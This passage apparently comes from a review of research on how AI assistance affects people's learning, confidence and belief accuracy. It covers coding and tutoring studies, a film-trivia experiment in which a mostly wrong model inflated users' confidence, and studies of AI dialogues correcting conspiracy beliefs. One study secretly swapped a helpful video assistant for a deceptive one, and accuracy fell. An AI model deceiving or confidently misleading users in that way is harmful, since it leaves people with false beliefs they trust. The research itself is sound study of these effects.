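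The two groups took about the same time on average, with no significant difference. All 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. Judging only by the finished work would therefore have slightly favored the AI. But the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

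The quiz measured what the programmers knew afterwards, not what they believed as they worked or how sure they were. It is still relevant to belief accuracy, because a programmer who misunderstands what code does has a false belief about it. In an earlier pilot study with 20 people, the AI group was faster but further behind on the quiz than in the main study. However, people without AI in the pilot had lost time on ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main study.

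What people learned seems to have depended on how they used the assistant. The four programmers who let it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more whatever they did. But the first two groups' times were so close that speed would have been a poor guide to what they had learned.

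Fan's (2026) review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, shows that AI help doesn't always reduce later knowledge. In one experiment with about 1,000 secondary-school students, access to a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on mathematics practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. Practice scores alone would not have revealed that the first version left students worse prepared. In another experiment that Fan describes, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later scores without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

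Comparisons between people who choose to ask an AI and people who don't are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. People who find the puzzles hard are presumably more likely to ask, which could produce this gap even if the help didn't affect learning. The study also found that people's performance with AI was an overestimate of how well they would do alone.

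### Confident answers from an unreliable AI

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what happens when an AI is usually wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They picked details that text on the internet rarely mentions, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered incorrectly.

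One of the experiments also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one:

| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

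Without AI, unpaid participants' average confidence was close to the share of answers they got right. With AI, they were right 10% of the time and about 76% confident. If we treat the confidence ratings as probabilities and give everyone the average rating, access to the AI worsens the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.52. Rating every answer at 50% would have scored 0.25. The actual scores depend on how each person's confidence varied from question to question.

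Performance and belief accuracy both fell here, and only confidence rose. An evaluator who asked people how sure they felt, or counted how many questions they attempted, would have concluded that the AI was helping. Paying people made them ask for the AI's advice slightly less often and raised their accuracy, but people with AI were still right only about half as often as people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. Without AI or payment, people declined to answer 17% of the questions in this experiment, but 32% in a later one that did not ask about confidence.

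These experiments show how people respond to a bad source that sounds confident. They don't show how AI affects accuracy in general, because several leading models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Confidence also doesn't always rise when people use AI. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people looked for facts in videos, and a helpful AI made them considerably more accurate. When the researchers secretly replaced it with a deceptive one, accuracy fell to about 20% among people who hadn't watched the relevant part. People with and without AI were almost equally confident, even though the AI's help made a large difference to accuracy, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in this study too.

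### When AI made beliefs more accurate

Conversation with an AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing. An AI restated it as a single claim, and people rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Those at 50 or above entered the experiment. In the second of two studies, 336 people discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, which argued against it; 364 read a single message written for them; and 203 talked with the AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rated the claim again.

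The control group is needed because people who start with extreme ratings tend to give less extreme ones the second time, whatever happens in between. AI dialogues reduced belief in the theories, and the effect persisted when a single message replaced the conversation. In the first study, with 1,290 people, it also persisted when the AI's answers were half as long, when people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and when the AI was told only to inform. It became much weaker only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments. This suggests that people were responding to the evidence, not just deferring to the AI.

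A lower rating is more accurate only if the theory is false. Most popular conspiracy theories are probably false, but a few have turned out to be true. The AI argued against every theory, so the study can't show whether it would have talked people out of true beliefs just as easily.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, used both true and false statements. In their experiment, 1,265 people rated political claims about topics such as inflation and immigration on a five-point scale, read three responses and could then change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the other group, one was a message from an AI that had news articles to draw on and adapted its style to the reader. Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on average with the AI's message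 and by 0.10 without it. (One table in the paper has the two groups' labels the wrong way round.)

The researchers had told this AI which statements were true, so its accuracy was artificial, as was the film assistant's inaccuracy. People's beliefs moved towards what the AI told them in both cases. The accuracy of people's beliefs after using an everyday assistant will therefore depend heavily on how often the assistant is right and whether they can tell when it is wrong. Neither Proma and colleagues nor Costello and colleagues gave people a task that depended on the corrected belief, so their experiments don't show whether the correction led to better decisions.
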